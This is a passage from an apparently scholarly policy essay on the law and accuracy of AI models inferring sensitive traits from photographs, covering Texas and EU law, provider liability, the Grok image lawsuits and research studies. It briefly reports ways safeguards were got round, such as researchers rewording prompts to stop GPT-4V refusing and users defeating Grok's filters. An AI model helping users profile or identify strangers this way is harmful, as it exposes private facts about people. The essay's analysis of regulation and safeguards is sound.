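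The duty therefore applies to the conduct of an organisation that has chosen a purpose, rather than to a general model, which has no single purpose. The company that trained the model doesn't know about the shop and couldn't explain why a customer's age matters there. The same model can produce a reasonable inference for the shop and an unreasonable one for the campaign firm. Wachter and Mittelstadt ask each organisation to supply the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say the model lacks, without restricting the model's abilities.

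The duty Wachter and Mittelstadt propose differs from an ordinary rule on use because it applies before anyone acts on an inference. An organisation would have to justify an inference that invades privacy even if no decision follows. This would close part of the gap in existing law but create more work for organisations. Wachter and Mittelstadt concede that legislators would have to balance the corresponding right against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The duty would also do little to stop people from making inferences out of private curiosity, because EU data protection law does not cover purely personal activities.

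### The Texas statute

Texas has put much of the case for regulating use into law. Its older biometric statute, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act, requires informed consent before anyone captures a person's biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, according to *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. These identifiers include a "record of hand or face geometry", wording close to that of Illinois's BIPA. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 149, amended the statute. Governor Greg Abbott signed the act in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

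The amendment exempts training on, processing or storing biometric identifiers to develop, evaluate or offer AI systems. Under this statute, a company can train a model on people's face geometry without their consent. The exemption ends, and consent is required again, when someone uses a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". A company that captures an identifier for training and later puts it to a commercial use outside the exemptions must follow the statute's rules on possessing and destroying the data, and it faces the statute's penalties.

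Request D (the person's name) therefore differs from the other four for the provider of a general model. Guessing someone's age, politics or sexual orientation doesn't identify that person, so the provider keeps its exemption however sensitive the trait is. Naming the person may end the exemption, but the wording doesn't make clear whether one customer's request for a name is enough or whether the provider itself must offer the system for identification.

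Identifying people doesn't always restore the duty, either. The act has a separate exemption for AI systems that prevent or detect fraud, harassment and other illegal activity, and it doesn't exclude systems that identify people. As worded, it could cover a shop's face recognition system for catching thieves.

The act's other rules mostly concern what people do with AI and what they intend. Government bodies may not use AI to give people a social score based on characteristics "known, inferred, or predicted" if the score may lead, for example, to unjustified bad treatment. The act does not forbid the inference itself. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and worse results for one group are not enough by themselves to prove intent. A developer does not become liable under these rules when someone else uses its system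 in a forbidden way. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the offender 60 days to correct the violation.

Moore & Van Allen consider most private organisations largely free of the act's stricter rules. An employer whose software guesses applicants' religion and rejects far more Muslims than Christians violates the act's ban on discrimination only if it meant to discriminate. This weakness comes from the intent requirement, and other states could regulate use without it, for instance by also penalising employers who discriminate through carelessness.

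### A guess that leads to nothing

Suppose a company uses a general model to guess the religion of its 1,000 employees from their staff photographs. A manager reads the list and deletes it. The company dismisses nobody and tells nobody, so there is nothing to punish under a rule on harmful use. Many employees would still feel wronged if they found out, because the company had sorted them into groups without asking how they see themselves. Wachter and Mittelstadt describe a loss of control over identity and how others perceive us, and call for a "right on how to be seen".

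One reply is that the company has wronged nobody. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, discusses what he calls the Inference Principle, by which a person who waives her right to privacy over some information also waives it over anything others infer from it. If the principle is right, an employee who publishes her own photograph can't complain about what people infer from it. The principle has some support in everyday life, since people often guess things about strangers on trains and few would call that a violation of rights.

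But the principle covers only people who have waived their privacy. An employee who needs a staff photograph to enter the building has hardly done so freely, and friends or strangers take many of the pictures that users show to models. Similarly, under Texas law, a person's picture being on the internet does not by itself count as consent to the capture of her biometric identifiers, unless she made the picture public herself. Even people who post their own pictures may not realise how much a model can infer from them.

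Supporters of regulating use have a better reply, that making the list is itself a use. The company chose to produce and store 1,000 guesses, and someone could have copied them before the manager deleted the file. Solove's focus on risk would justify a rule against producing and storing such guesses. That rule would be close to the duty that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose, so supporters of regulating use would have to accept some regulation of inference by organisations.

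Rules on use would still not cover a man who asks a model a single question about a colleague and tells nobody the answer. Supporters of such rules would have to say that the law should tolerate his question as it tolerates a private suspicion. That is easy to accept if the model guesses no better than he would, but much harder if the model is usually right.

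## The case for making providers answer for foreseeable misuse

Supporters of a third position, like supporters of regulating use, would leave a model's abilities alone and punish people who do harm with its answers. They would also make providers partly responsible by requiring them to take reasonable steps against misuse they could have foreseen. When a man asks a general model whether his colleague is gay and tells nobody the answer, the company that runs the model is the only other party who could notice.

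The duty would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable misuse. A provider that did so would not be liable just because one user got past its safeguards, but forbidding the misuse in its terms of use would not be enough to avoid liability.

### Why the provider

Anyone who offers a model that answers questions about photographs can predict that some users will ask about strangers' religion or sexual orientation. Tömekçe and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could infer private facts from pictures of people's homes, so a provider can hardly say now that it didn't expect such requests.

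The provider is also better placed than anyone to notice misuse. The police depend on complaints, but a company that runs a model on its own servers processes every request. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI offered these figures in its own defence, but they suggest that a provider can detect a great deal of misuse when it looks for it.

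Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a provider can't see why someone makes a request. So this premise supports a duty to act on requests that are suspicious in themselves and on patterns across many requests, but not a duty to guess at motives.

Supporters also argue that the provider can prevent harm more easily than anyone else. One change to the model or its filters covers every user at once. Otherwise, each potential victim would have to keep her pictures off the internet, and prosecutors would have to find the culprits one by one. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called such a party the cheapest cost avoider and argued that accident law should generally make it bear the cost of accidents. Whether the provider is the cheapest cost avoider depends on how many legitimate requests its refusals would also block.

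The last premise is that the provider earns money from additional users, while the people in the photographs bear the harm. This alone proves little, since telephone companies also earn money from fraudsters' calls, and few people hold them responsible for every fraud. It is a better reason to make the provider pay for safeguards than to make it pay for all the harm its users cause.

### The comparison with defective products

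Courts have long held manufacturers responsible for some uses they never intended. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver sued after his steering column struck him in a head-on collision. General Motors argued that collisions are not an intended use of cars. A US appeals court ruled that because collisions are foreseeable, the manufacturer had to take reasonable care to make them less dangerous. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

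That test lets supporters answer Perault's point that no special regime governs hammers. A hammer manufacturer has no alternative design that would drive nails but couldn't injure people. A model provider does have an alternative if it can make a model that describes a photograph of someone but declines to guess the person's religion.

Guns are a harder comparison for supporters of provider liability. American courts mostly rejected suits that blamed gun makers for shootings, and in 2005 Congress barred most such suits. Like a shooter, a man who asks a model about his colleague acts deliberately, whereas the driver in *Larsen* had an accident. Supporters can reply that a gun maker loses control of a gun once it is sold, while the provider of a hosted model produces each answer itself and can refuse the next one.

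Product liability is also a poor way to compensate people for what a model guesses about them, because it deals mainly with injury and damaged property. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products covers software, but the harms it lists are death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A colleague whose secret a model revealed would often get nothing. Supporters would therefore do better to borrow the test of a reasonable alternative design from product liability and let a regulator enforce it.

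### What the duty could contain

A provider would first write terms of use that forbid harmful inferences. Terms stop few people, but they give the provider grounds to close an account. The provider would also choose some requests that the model must refuse, test before release whether it reliably refuses them, and watch for users who ask the same question about many photographs.

A provider can also tell firms that build products on its model what the model is unsuitable for. The shop in request B, for instance, should know how often the model mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult. The provider can give different users different access as well. A bank that wants to guess ethnicity to check its lending software for discrimination could get that function under a contract after proving its identity, while anonymous accounts could not.

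For request C, the question about the colleague, a provider under this duty would train its model to decline, so the man would probably get no answer. Monitoring would add nothing, because a single question doesn't show a pattern. He could still get round the refusal by asking for a description and drawing his own conclusions.

If the model answers him, nobody will complain, so a regulator would have to test the model itself, for example by sending it 1,000 such questions with photographs of volunteers. A provider whose model answered 400 of them would have to explain why.

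The duty works better on request E, in which a campaign firm sorts 100,000 profile photographs by presumed politics. If the provider flagged any account that asked the same question about more than 200 people in a day, it would flag the firm after 0.2 percent of the job. To stay below the limit, the firm would need 500 accounts for one day or one account for 500 days, and 500 new accounts asking the same question are easy to notice.

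A museum cataloguing 100,000 portraits would set off the same alarm, so the provider should ask what the customer is doing before it closes the account. If the firm answers that it is targeting voters by their presumed politics and the provider keeps selling to it, both are liable. If the firm lies convincingly, the provider has done what it reasonably could, and only the firm is to blame.

Monitoring itself reduces users' privacy, because the provider has to keep some record of the pictures and questions they send. Counting repeated questions requires a much smaller record than reading conversations does.

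### The dispute over Grok's images

No court has decided whether a provider is liable for its model's guesses about people in photographs. The closest current dispute concerns sexualised images. According to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025. Users of the social network X could tag Grok in a reply to have it alter a picture someone else had posted.

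The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million Grok images. From these it estimated that users had made and posted about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, gives these figures from Oregon's complaint. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so it is less precise than the overall estimate, but the figures are enough to show that the misuse was widespread.

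In January more than 30 attorneys general wrote to xAI. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, they asked how the company would end Grok's ability to produce such images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible and let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. The first request concerns what the system can do, and a duty on providers might include steps like the other three.

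Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that used to be called xAI on November 23, 2026. Both states rely on existing consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Neither court has ruled on the allegations.

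Oregon alleges in its complaint that Grok lacked industry-standard protections. Silverman lists adequate testing by simulated attackers before release, filters on requests and outputs, outside evaluation, and monitoring of the tricks people use to get around restrictions. Virginia alleges that the omission was deliberate and that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Both states point to a "spicy mode" that the companies advertised.

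The company blames its users, saying that they broke its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards. It also says that it tightened these safeguards after the misuse earlier in the year, and that its software now screens every request and image. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that the company has sued one of these users. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) The two sides disagree about how much the company did beforehand, and a court would have to decide that question under a duty of reasonable steps.

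Private claimants are testing similar arguments. Women in a proposed California class action allege that xAI abandoned industry-standard safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (2026), and another suit relies on Illinois biometric law. In London, the MP Jess Asato has brought a High Court claim over whether a developer is liable for sexualised images its users generate, according to Stanciuc's *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (2026).

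The EU has already written this kind of duty into law. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for the purpose. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also covers systems whose production of such images is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because they lack "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

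A legislator could copy that clause and replace intimate images with guesses about an identifiable person's sexual orientation. In its guidelines on the Act's older bans, the Commission already expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

### From images to guesses

If a provider promised that its model never guessed sensitive traits and the model routinely did, a state could easily adapt the claim about misleading assurances from the Grok litigation. But a provider could avoid that claim by promising nothing. Oregon's argument about inadequate safeguards would be the more useful precedent because it doesn't depend on a promise.

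Even so, both states are suing on behalf of consumers. Someone who posts pictures on X may have relied on the company's assurances. A stranger photographed on a train has no dealings with the provider and has not relied on its assurances, so it is less clear that consumer law protects her.

Evidence would also be harder to collect, because a guess about someone's religion stays in a private conversation. Grok's images appeared in public, where researchers could sample them and victims could find them.

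The greatest difference between the Grok case and guesses about people is the value of the ordinary use. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make a sexual image of a real person without her consent, and much of that material is illegal whatever its purpose. Guesses about people have legitimate uses, such as the shop's question about age and the bank's check for discrimination. Sexual orientation is probably the inference most like the Grok case, and age the least like it.

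### The fear of refusing too much

Critics of such a duty say that "reasonable" is too vague, and that providers unsure what the law requires will refuse anything doubtful. They can cite Minnesota's ban on tools that make sexualised images without consent. Since August 1, 2026, the state can fine companies 500,000 dollars for each unlawful access or download. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech and could cover pictures of shirtless men, swimwear or a satirical image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. A judge declined to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is largely unsympathetic to xAI but also describes the law as too broadly drafted.

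If refusing a harmless request costs a provider five cents in lost business, one $500,000 fine costs as much as 10 million refusals. A provider that faced that fine for each guess about a person would probably stop describing people, and the blind user in request A would lose the most.

Supporters can reasonably reply that negligence law has always relied on reasonable care, and that courts and regulators fill in the details over time. Legislators can also reduce the vagueness by listing the few inferences a model must refuse, perhaps including sexual orientation, and by protecting providers that pass a published test. The test could count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful answers.

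The penalty should be for the missing safeguard, not for each answer. Oregon's suit is closer to this, since the state asks the court to treat each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic as a violation, with a penalty of up to $25,000 if it is willful. With those changes, the objection is much weaker for sexual orientation, but less so for traits such as ethnicity, where the provider would have to judge which customers have a good reason to ask.

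### Models that anyone can download

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its provider has no requests to monitor and no accounts to suspend, so the provider's position resembles the gun maker's. Two premises for the duty, that the provider sees the most and can act most easily, no longer hold after release.

Supporters reply that the duty would depend on what each provider can do. Before release, an open-weight provider can test its model, train it to refuse defined requests and filter the training data. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, recommends such filtering to providers of image, video and audio models under the EU's new ban. Many customers also run open-weight models on the servers of hosting companies, which process the requests and could take over the monitoring.

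This reply leaves legislators with a difficult choice about what counts as "effective". If users can strip out a trained refusal, a strict regulator might conclude that no open-weight model has effective safeguards, which would amount to banning them. A lenient regulator would accept safeguards that users can remove, and people who wanted forbidden guesses would move to open-weight models. The lenient reading would still stop the man in request C if he uses whatever chatbot is already on his phone. It would do little to stop the campaign firm, which can hire someone to run a model on its own machines, but the firm has staff and records, so prosecutors have a better chance of catching it under a rule on use.

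## How accurately models infer traits from faces and from surroundings

The harm a model's guess does by itself depends largely on how often the model is right. There is weak evidence that models can accurately infer hidden traits from a face alone, and much stronger evidence that they can accurately infer facts about people from their rooms, streets and belongings.

### Sexual orientation and politics from profile pictures

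The dispute about faces is older than general models. Kosinski and Wang, in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), collected more than 35,000 photographs from an American dating website, whose members had stated which sex they were looking for. A face recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned which numbers were typical of gay and of straight members. When given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model picked the gay man 81 percent of the time, and with five photographs of each, 91 percent. Its accuracy was lower for women. Human judges shown one photograph of each man were right 61 percent of the time.

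Kosinski (2021) ran a similar test for politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, using pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating website in the United States, Canada and Britain. Software cropped each picture tightly around the face to remove most of the background, and an openly available face recognition algorithm turned it into 2,048 numbers. Given one liberal and one conservative, a model using these numbers could tell which was which 72 percent of the time. People are right about 55 percent of the time on similar tasks, and a 100-question personality questionnaire gave 66 percent accuracy. Part of the model's accuracy comes from demographics, since older people, men and white people in the United States are more often conservative. But accuracy fell only to 69 percent when Kosinski compared people of the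 same age, gender and ethnicity.

These percentages measure ranking. The model gives every face a score $s$, and its accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen conservative scores higher than a randomly chosen liberal:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(s_{\text{conservative}} > s_{\text{liberal}})$$

The campaign firm in request E has one face at a time rather than a pair, so it has to choose a cut-off score. If both camps are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, getting 72 percent of pairs right corresponds to getting about 66 percent of individuals right. About 66,000 of the firm's 100,000 labels would then be correct, compared with 50,000 from random guessing. The real result would be worse, because Kosinski left out everyone who chose "centrist", some other label or no view, which was about half of the dating website's members. That might still be accurate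 enough for a firm that pays a fraction of a cent per message.

### Bone structure or grooming

Kosinski and Wang suggested that their result fitted a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) summarises the critics' reply that such classifiers often pick up how people present themselves, which varies with culture, rather than anything biological.

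In *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell argue that grooming and selfie habits could help explain how a neural network infers sexual orientation from photographs. They used a survey of 8,000 Americans to test a simple rule on pairs of women, one lesbian and one straight. Guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither do, is right for 63 percent of pairs. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things like long hair, lipstick and glasses, raises accuracy to 70 percent, close to what the network achieved for women from one photograph. They also point out that a camera held low makes the chin look larger, so an apparent difference in bones can come from how people take selfies.

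The finding has held up. Kosinski and Wang list two successful replications, including Leuner (2019), who used 20,910 new photographs from dating websites and reached 68 percent accuracy for men and 77 percent for women. When Leuner blurred the pictures so heavily that little except colour and brightness remained, accuracy was still 63 and 72 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the signal is mostly anatomy. But Leuner also found that the models' predictions hardly changed when the same person put on make-up or glasses, so the cues critics list can't be the whole explanation.

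Kosinski tested some of these cues for politics. Head position alone predicted political orientation with 58 percent accuracy and facial expression with 57 percent, while glasses and facial hair were nearly useless. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and looked surprised more often. Together, all the cues he could name reached 59 percent, while the full algorithm reached 73 percent on the same Facebook pictures. He concedes that liberals and conservatives may not have innately different faces, because better measurements of pose, expression and similar cues might account for all of the algorithm's accuracy.

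In a later experiment he and his colleagues photographed people without expression under standard conditions. Algorithms and human judges could still predict politics to some extent, which surprised him, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*. But the effect was small. Even with age, gender and ethnicity added, the algorithm's predictions correlated with people's politics at 0.31, which leaves about 90 percent of the variation unexplained. On ordinary photographs of 3,401 politicians, the correlation for the face alone was about 0.13. Stable facial features may carry some information about politics, but far too little to infer much about any one person.

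Kosinski thinks the source of the signal matters little for privacy, since hardly anyone can keep up a different expression and head position in every photograph. That is a fair point about politics, but the source probably matters a good deal for sexual orientation. A gay man on a dating website wants other gay men to notice him, whereas one who hides his orientation at work has good reason to look like his straight colleagues in the staff photograph. If the classifier relies mostly on presentation, it will be least accurate for people who hide their orientation.

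### What a positive guess is worth

The Economist, in *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality* (2017), pointed out that the 91 percent accuracy figure applies only when one of the two men in a pair is gay. It said accuracy would be much lower outside the laboratory, because most men aren't gay.

Suppose 5 percent of people have a trait, and a classifier is right about 80 percent of those who have it and 80 percent of those who don't. Someone runs it on 1,000 people.

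| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not have it | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 230 people, and 40 of them have the trait, or about 17 percent. In general, if $p$ is the share of people with the trait, $a$ the share of them that the classifier flags and $b$ the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then

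$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17.$$

Answering "no" for all 1,000 photographs would be right 950 times, while the classifier is right 800 times. For the man in request C, a positive answer raises the probability that his colleague is gay from one in twenty to about one in six, so he would still very likely be wrong to conclude that his colleague is gay.

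A classifier's flags are more often right when the trait is common. If half the population is conservative, the same classifier is right about 80 percent of the people it flags, so a campaign firm would get a smaller share of false positives than someone looking for a rare trait. The risk also depends on what the user wants. Kosinski and Wang simulated a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. Of the 100 men the model ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were, as were nine of the top ten. So a blackmailer who needs a few victims and doesn't care which would do far better than someone who wants to know about one particular person. Using a model to scan 1,000 profiles poses a different risk from using it to answer one question, even if it is equally accurate in both cases.

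Wrong guesses can also do harm, because the person acting on them can't tell the 190 wrong guesses from the 40 right ones. A manager who avoids gay staff would pass over all 230 people. Datta and colleagues report that 66 countries criminalise same-sex activity and that six UN member states can punish it with death. An official in one of these countries might start an investigation on suspicion alone, and the accused would find it hard to prove they weren't gay. The errors probably aren't random either. If the classifier relies on grooming, it is more likely to misclassify straight women who have short hair and wear no make-up.

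Under the duty to justify inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose, an employer would have to defend a figure like 17 percent.

### General models and faces

General models do well on visible traits. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave PaliGemma, a small open-weight Google model, extra training on labelled faces. On 10,954 faces it had not processed before, it identified gender correctly 95.8 percent of the time, race (out of seven groups) 81.1 percent and age (out of five bands) 80 percent. On a separate set of 3,999 faces, it identified the correct expression out of eight 59.4 percent of the time.

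The age result is less impressive than it looks because just over half of the test faces were in the 20 to 39 band, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 51 percent. The bands also don't help the shop in request B, because a boy of 12 and a man of 19 fall in the same one. For race, the correct answer was whatever label the annotators had chosen, so the score measures agreement with them. The person in the photograph might have answered differently.

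There is less evidence on hidden traits, partly because the leading models usually decline to answer. Datta and colleagues asked OpenAI and Google models whether the people in 150 computer-generated faces were gay or straight, and both companies' models consistently refused to say. The same companies' image models mostly complied when asked to redraw 1,002 artificial faces to look gay and to look straight, with no flags, symbols or additional people. In a pilot, the models had sometimes added a partner or a rainbow pin. A separate classifier could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83 to 88 percent of the time. When both sets of pictures came from the same instruction, its accuracy was 50 to 53 percent, about chance.

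These faces don't belong to real people, so there is no correct answer about their sexual orientation. The numbers therefore measure how fixed the models' idea of a gay face is, not how accurate the models are. A model that did answer request C would probably draw on the same idea, which gives some support to the critics who attribute such answers to stereotypes. Its answer about a stranger's face could sound accurate and stay the same from one day to the next, yet still be wrong.

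### Rooms, kitchens and everyday videos

Tömekçe and colleagues chose pictures that mostly don't show people. They took photographs from Reddit, a discussion site where members usually write under pseudonyms, and labelled what each revealed about the person who posted it, with no limit on time or web searches. They then read each poster's last 100 comments and discarded any label the comments contradicted. They tested seven models on the remaining 554 labels, which covered eight attributes.

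The best model, GPT-4V, got 77.6 percent right after the researchers reworded their requests to stop it from refusing. The best open-weight model got 66.4 percent and the weakest 53.3 percent. GPT-4V did best on the person's sex (94.5 percent) and where they lived (87.0 percent), although the location figure includes answers that named only the right country. It did much worse on income (46.3 percent). When software let the model zoom in on details it chose, the share of answers that also got the city or state right rose from 58 to 65 percent.

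The researchers spent about 40 hours labelling the pictures, work that would cost $1,400 at their university's rates. GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12, or roughly two cents per guess compared with $2.50 for the researchers.

The 77.6 percent score measures how often the model matches a patient investigator on pictures that contain clues, because the researchers kept a label only if they had been able to work it out themselves. A random picture of a kitchen may contain no clues. For ethical reasons, the researchers also left out more sensitive traits, such as race and mental health, so the study provides little direct evidence about religion or politics. The ranking of the tested models closely matched their ranking on a general test of visual reasoning, and GPT-4V is now several generations old, so current models probably do better wherever a picture contains a clue.

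Reported accuracy can depend heavily on whether a model may decline to answer. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos published by 58 people in China, and asked models and 60 human judges to infer seven attributes of the people who made them. They call the models' ability superhuman. Their most striking result for occupation, which had 22 options, is 76.9 percent accuracy for GPT-4o mini against 29.9 percent for people. But the models were allowed to answer "unknown", and GPT-4o mini did so 96.5 percent of the time in that test. In 100 attempts it would have given three or four answers, about three of them correct, while the human judges guessed every time and got about 30 right.

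Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from 15 still frames per video, is a fairer comparison. It gave an occupation in 43 percent of cases and was right in 68 percent of those, or about 29 percent of all cases. It was therefore right about as often as the human judges, with far fewer wrong answers. Declining to answer some cases arguably makes it more useful to someone prying than a higher score would, since he knows which answers to trust. Income was again hard to infer. With six bands to choose from, random guessing is right about 17 percent of the time. People were right 22.8 percent of the time, and one of Alibaba's larger models, given the full videos, was right 18.4 percent of the time.

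*MultiPriv* tests whether models can combine facts about a person, using 36 attributes that include health records and financial accounts. Its dataset covers 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description. The questions include whether two pictures belong to the same person and what one fact about someone implies about another. The best open model, Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.874 out of 1 on these reasoning tasks. A version with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, scored 0.871. GPT-5 scored only 0.46, but it declined many of the questions and was right on 91 percent of those it answered. Models did considerably worse at finding and copying out private details in single images, where the highest score was 0.579.

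The people in *MultiPriv* were fictional, and the researchers deliberately built links between the pictures. Real albums are messier and many contain no such links, so real accuracy is probably lower. The comparison between models is more reliable than the scores, and it suggests that profiling people doesn't require a big model.

In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) tested the easier task of detecting whether an image shows an attribute at all. They ran three small open models on 8,000 images for each of 67 attributes. For most attributes, the average of the accuracy on images that show the attribute and the accuracy on images that don't was above 75 percent. The models agreed most on age group, gender, hair colour, spectators and partly visible faces.

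They also reported attributes more often than the human annotators had. Hrynenko and colleagues checked 50 of these extra reports for each of the five. The models were right about age group in 64 percent of them, where the annotators had missed it. They were right about gender in only 18 percent, and most of the mistakes involved statues, drawings and dolls. Models this small can therefore notice that a photograph contains personal information, but a filter built on them would also flag many objects that only look like people.

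A ban on inferring traits from biometric data would not cover inferences from a person's surroundings, which can also be accurate. Of the 554 labels that Tömekçe and colleagues used, 500 came from pictures with no part of a person in them, and GPT-4V got 76.4 percent of those right. The campaign firm could crop the faces out of its 100,000 profile photographs and sort people by bumper stickers, bookshelves and the view from the window. For many people, the firm would probably learn more from these than from their faces.

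When a picture shows both a face and a room, a model's own explanation is not good evidence of which one led to its guess. Zhang and colleagues had models name the objects behind each guess, then covered those objects and had the models guess again. The explanations matched the results for gender but matched them poorly for several other attributes. For instance, models often cited mobile phones, although phones tended to lead to wrong guesses. A provider that wanted to show it had obeyed a rule about faces would need tests like these.

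### From a guess to an identity

A model that can estimate a woman's age from her face can't necessarily identify her, but the two abilities could go together, since both rely on numbers computed from the face. Marshalkin (2026) measured how far they do in *Position*, which argues for treating age estimation differently from face recognition. He tested 14 models, including age estimators, a dedicated face recognition network and general-purpose image encoders, on three standard sets of face pairs. For each model, he checked whether two pictures of the same person produced similar internal numbers.

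Engineers usually fix the rate of false matches, in which a system mistakes two different people for the same person, and then measure how many true pairs it misses. Marshalkin allowed one false match in 100. On the easiest set, the face recognition network missed 0.23 percent of true pairs and the age estimators missed between 27 and 95 percent. American federal guidelines for checking identity allow only one false match in 10,000 and recommend missing fewer than 5 percent of true pairs. At that false match rate, the age estimators missed 64 percent or more. When the two pictures were up to 30 years apart, they missed nearly all true pairs even with one false match in 100 allowed, although one might expect a network that had learned about ageing to do better.

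Marshalkin discloses in the paper that he works for Sumsub, which makes one of the age estimators he tested. His numbers are convincing, but his conclusion that such models "cannot identify individuals" is a little too strong. The best age estimator, Sumsub's, recognized 73 percent of true pairs on the easy set. Suppose someone used it to compare a new photograph with those of 50 colleagues. At a false-match rate of one in 100, it would match the right colleague about 73 percent of the time and return an average of 0.5 false matches. With a million photographs, it would return about 10,000 false matches. So the model is useless for finding a stranger in a city, but of some use to a person who already knows that the stranger is a colleague.

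The general-purpose encoders are more relevant to general models, which rely on similar components. Meta's Perception Encoder was not trained to match faces, but it missed only 21 percent of true pairs on the easy set, fewer than any age estimator. Marshalkin then froze each network and trained a small add-on with a large collection of faces sorted by identity. With the add-on, the Perception Encoder missed 3 percent and Sumsub's age estimator missed 2 percent. Both still did badly on harder pairs, missing about a third when one picture showed the person in profile and about two thirds or more when the pictures were taken up to 30 years apart. These networks therefore contain some information about identity, and anyone who can download one can extract part of it. Marshalkin responds that the add-on makes a new system and that the original photograph contains the same information.

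Full general models, asked in words whether two pictures show the same person, are also weak on hard pairs. The best open model that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested scored 93.3 percent on the easy set, against 99.8 for a dedicated network. Random answers would score 50. When the pictures were taken 30 years apart, the open model scored 66.0 percent and the dedicated network 98.3. The open model was also much worse with some groups than with others, scoring 76.7 percent on white faces and 60.4 on African faces, while the dedicated network scored above 97 percent for every group. A shop that used a general model like this to recognise banned customers would accuse a lot of innocent people, and a disproportionate number of them would probably be black.

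Famous people are an exception. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified leading election candidates in Instagram stories with an error rate of about 11.5 percent. It did much better than a dedicated face model, which performed poorly on small and blurry faces in the background. Campaign pictures often include names and party logos, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would recognise a stranger.

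A general model is more likely to help identify a stranger from the surroundings than from the face. One task in *MultiPriv* was to connect known facts with the right person across several images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.889 on it in English. If a user asks a general model to name a woman photographed on a balcony, the model will probably fail to recognise her face. But it may recognise the street, read the name of a school on her son's jacket and notice the logo on her work bag, and the user can then find her by entering those three facts into an ordinary search engine.

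## Whether the EU ban on biometric categorisation reaches general models

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that guess certain sensitive traits from people's bodies. If a company builds and sells a program that picks out gay people in photographs, the ban plainly applies. It is much less clear whether the ban applies to a chatbot that could do the same if a user asked. The answer depends largely on the word "purpose" in the Act's definitions.

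### What Article 5(1)(g) forbids

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the Act has banned biometric categorisation that aims to infer any of six traits: a person's sexual orientation, sex life, race, politics, religion (or philosophical beliefs) and membership of a trade union. The maximum fine is the same as for the ban on intimate images, which for a large company is 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

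The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the best guide to how regulators will read the ban, although they bind nobody and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission divides the ban into five conditions, all of which must hold:

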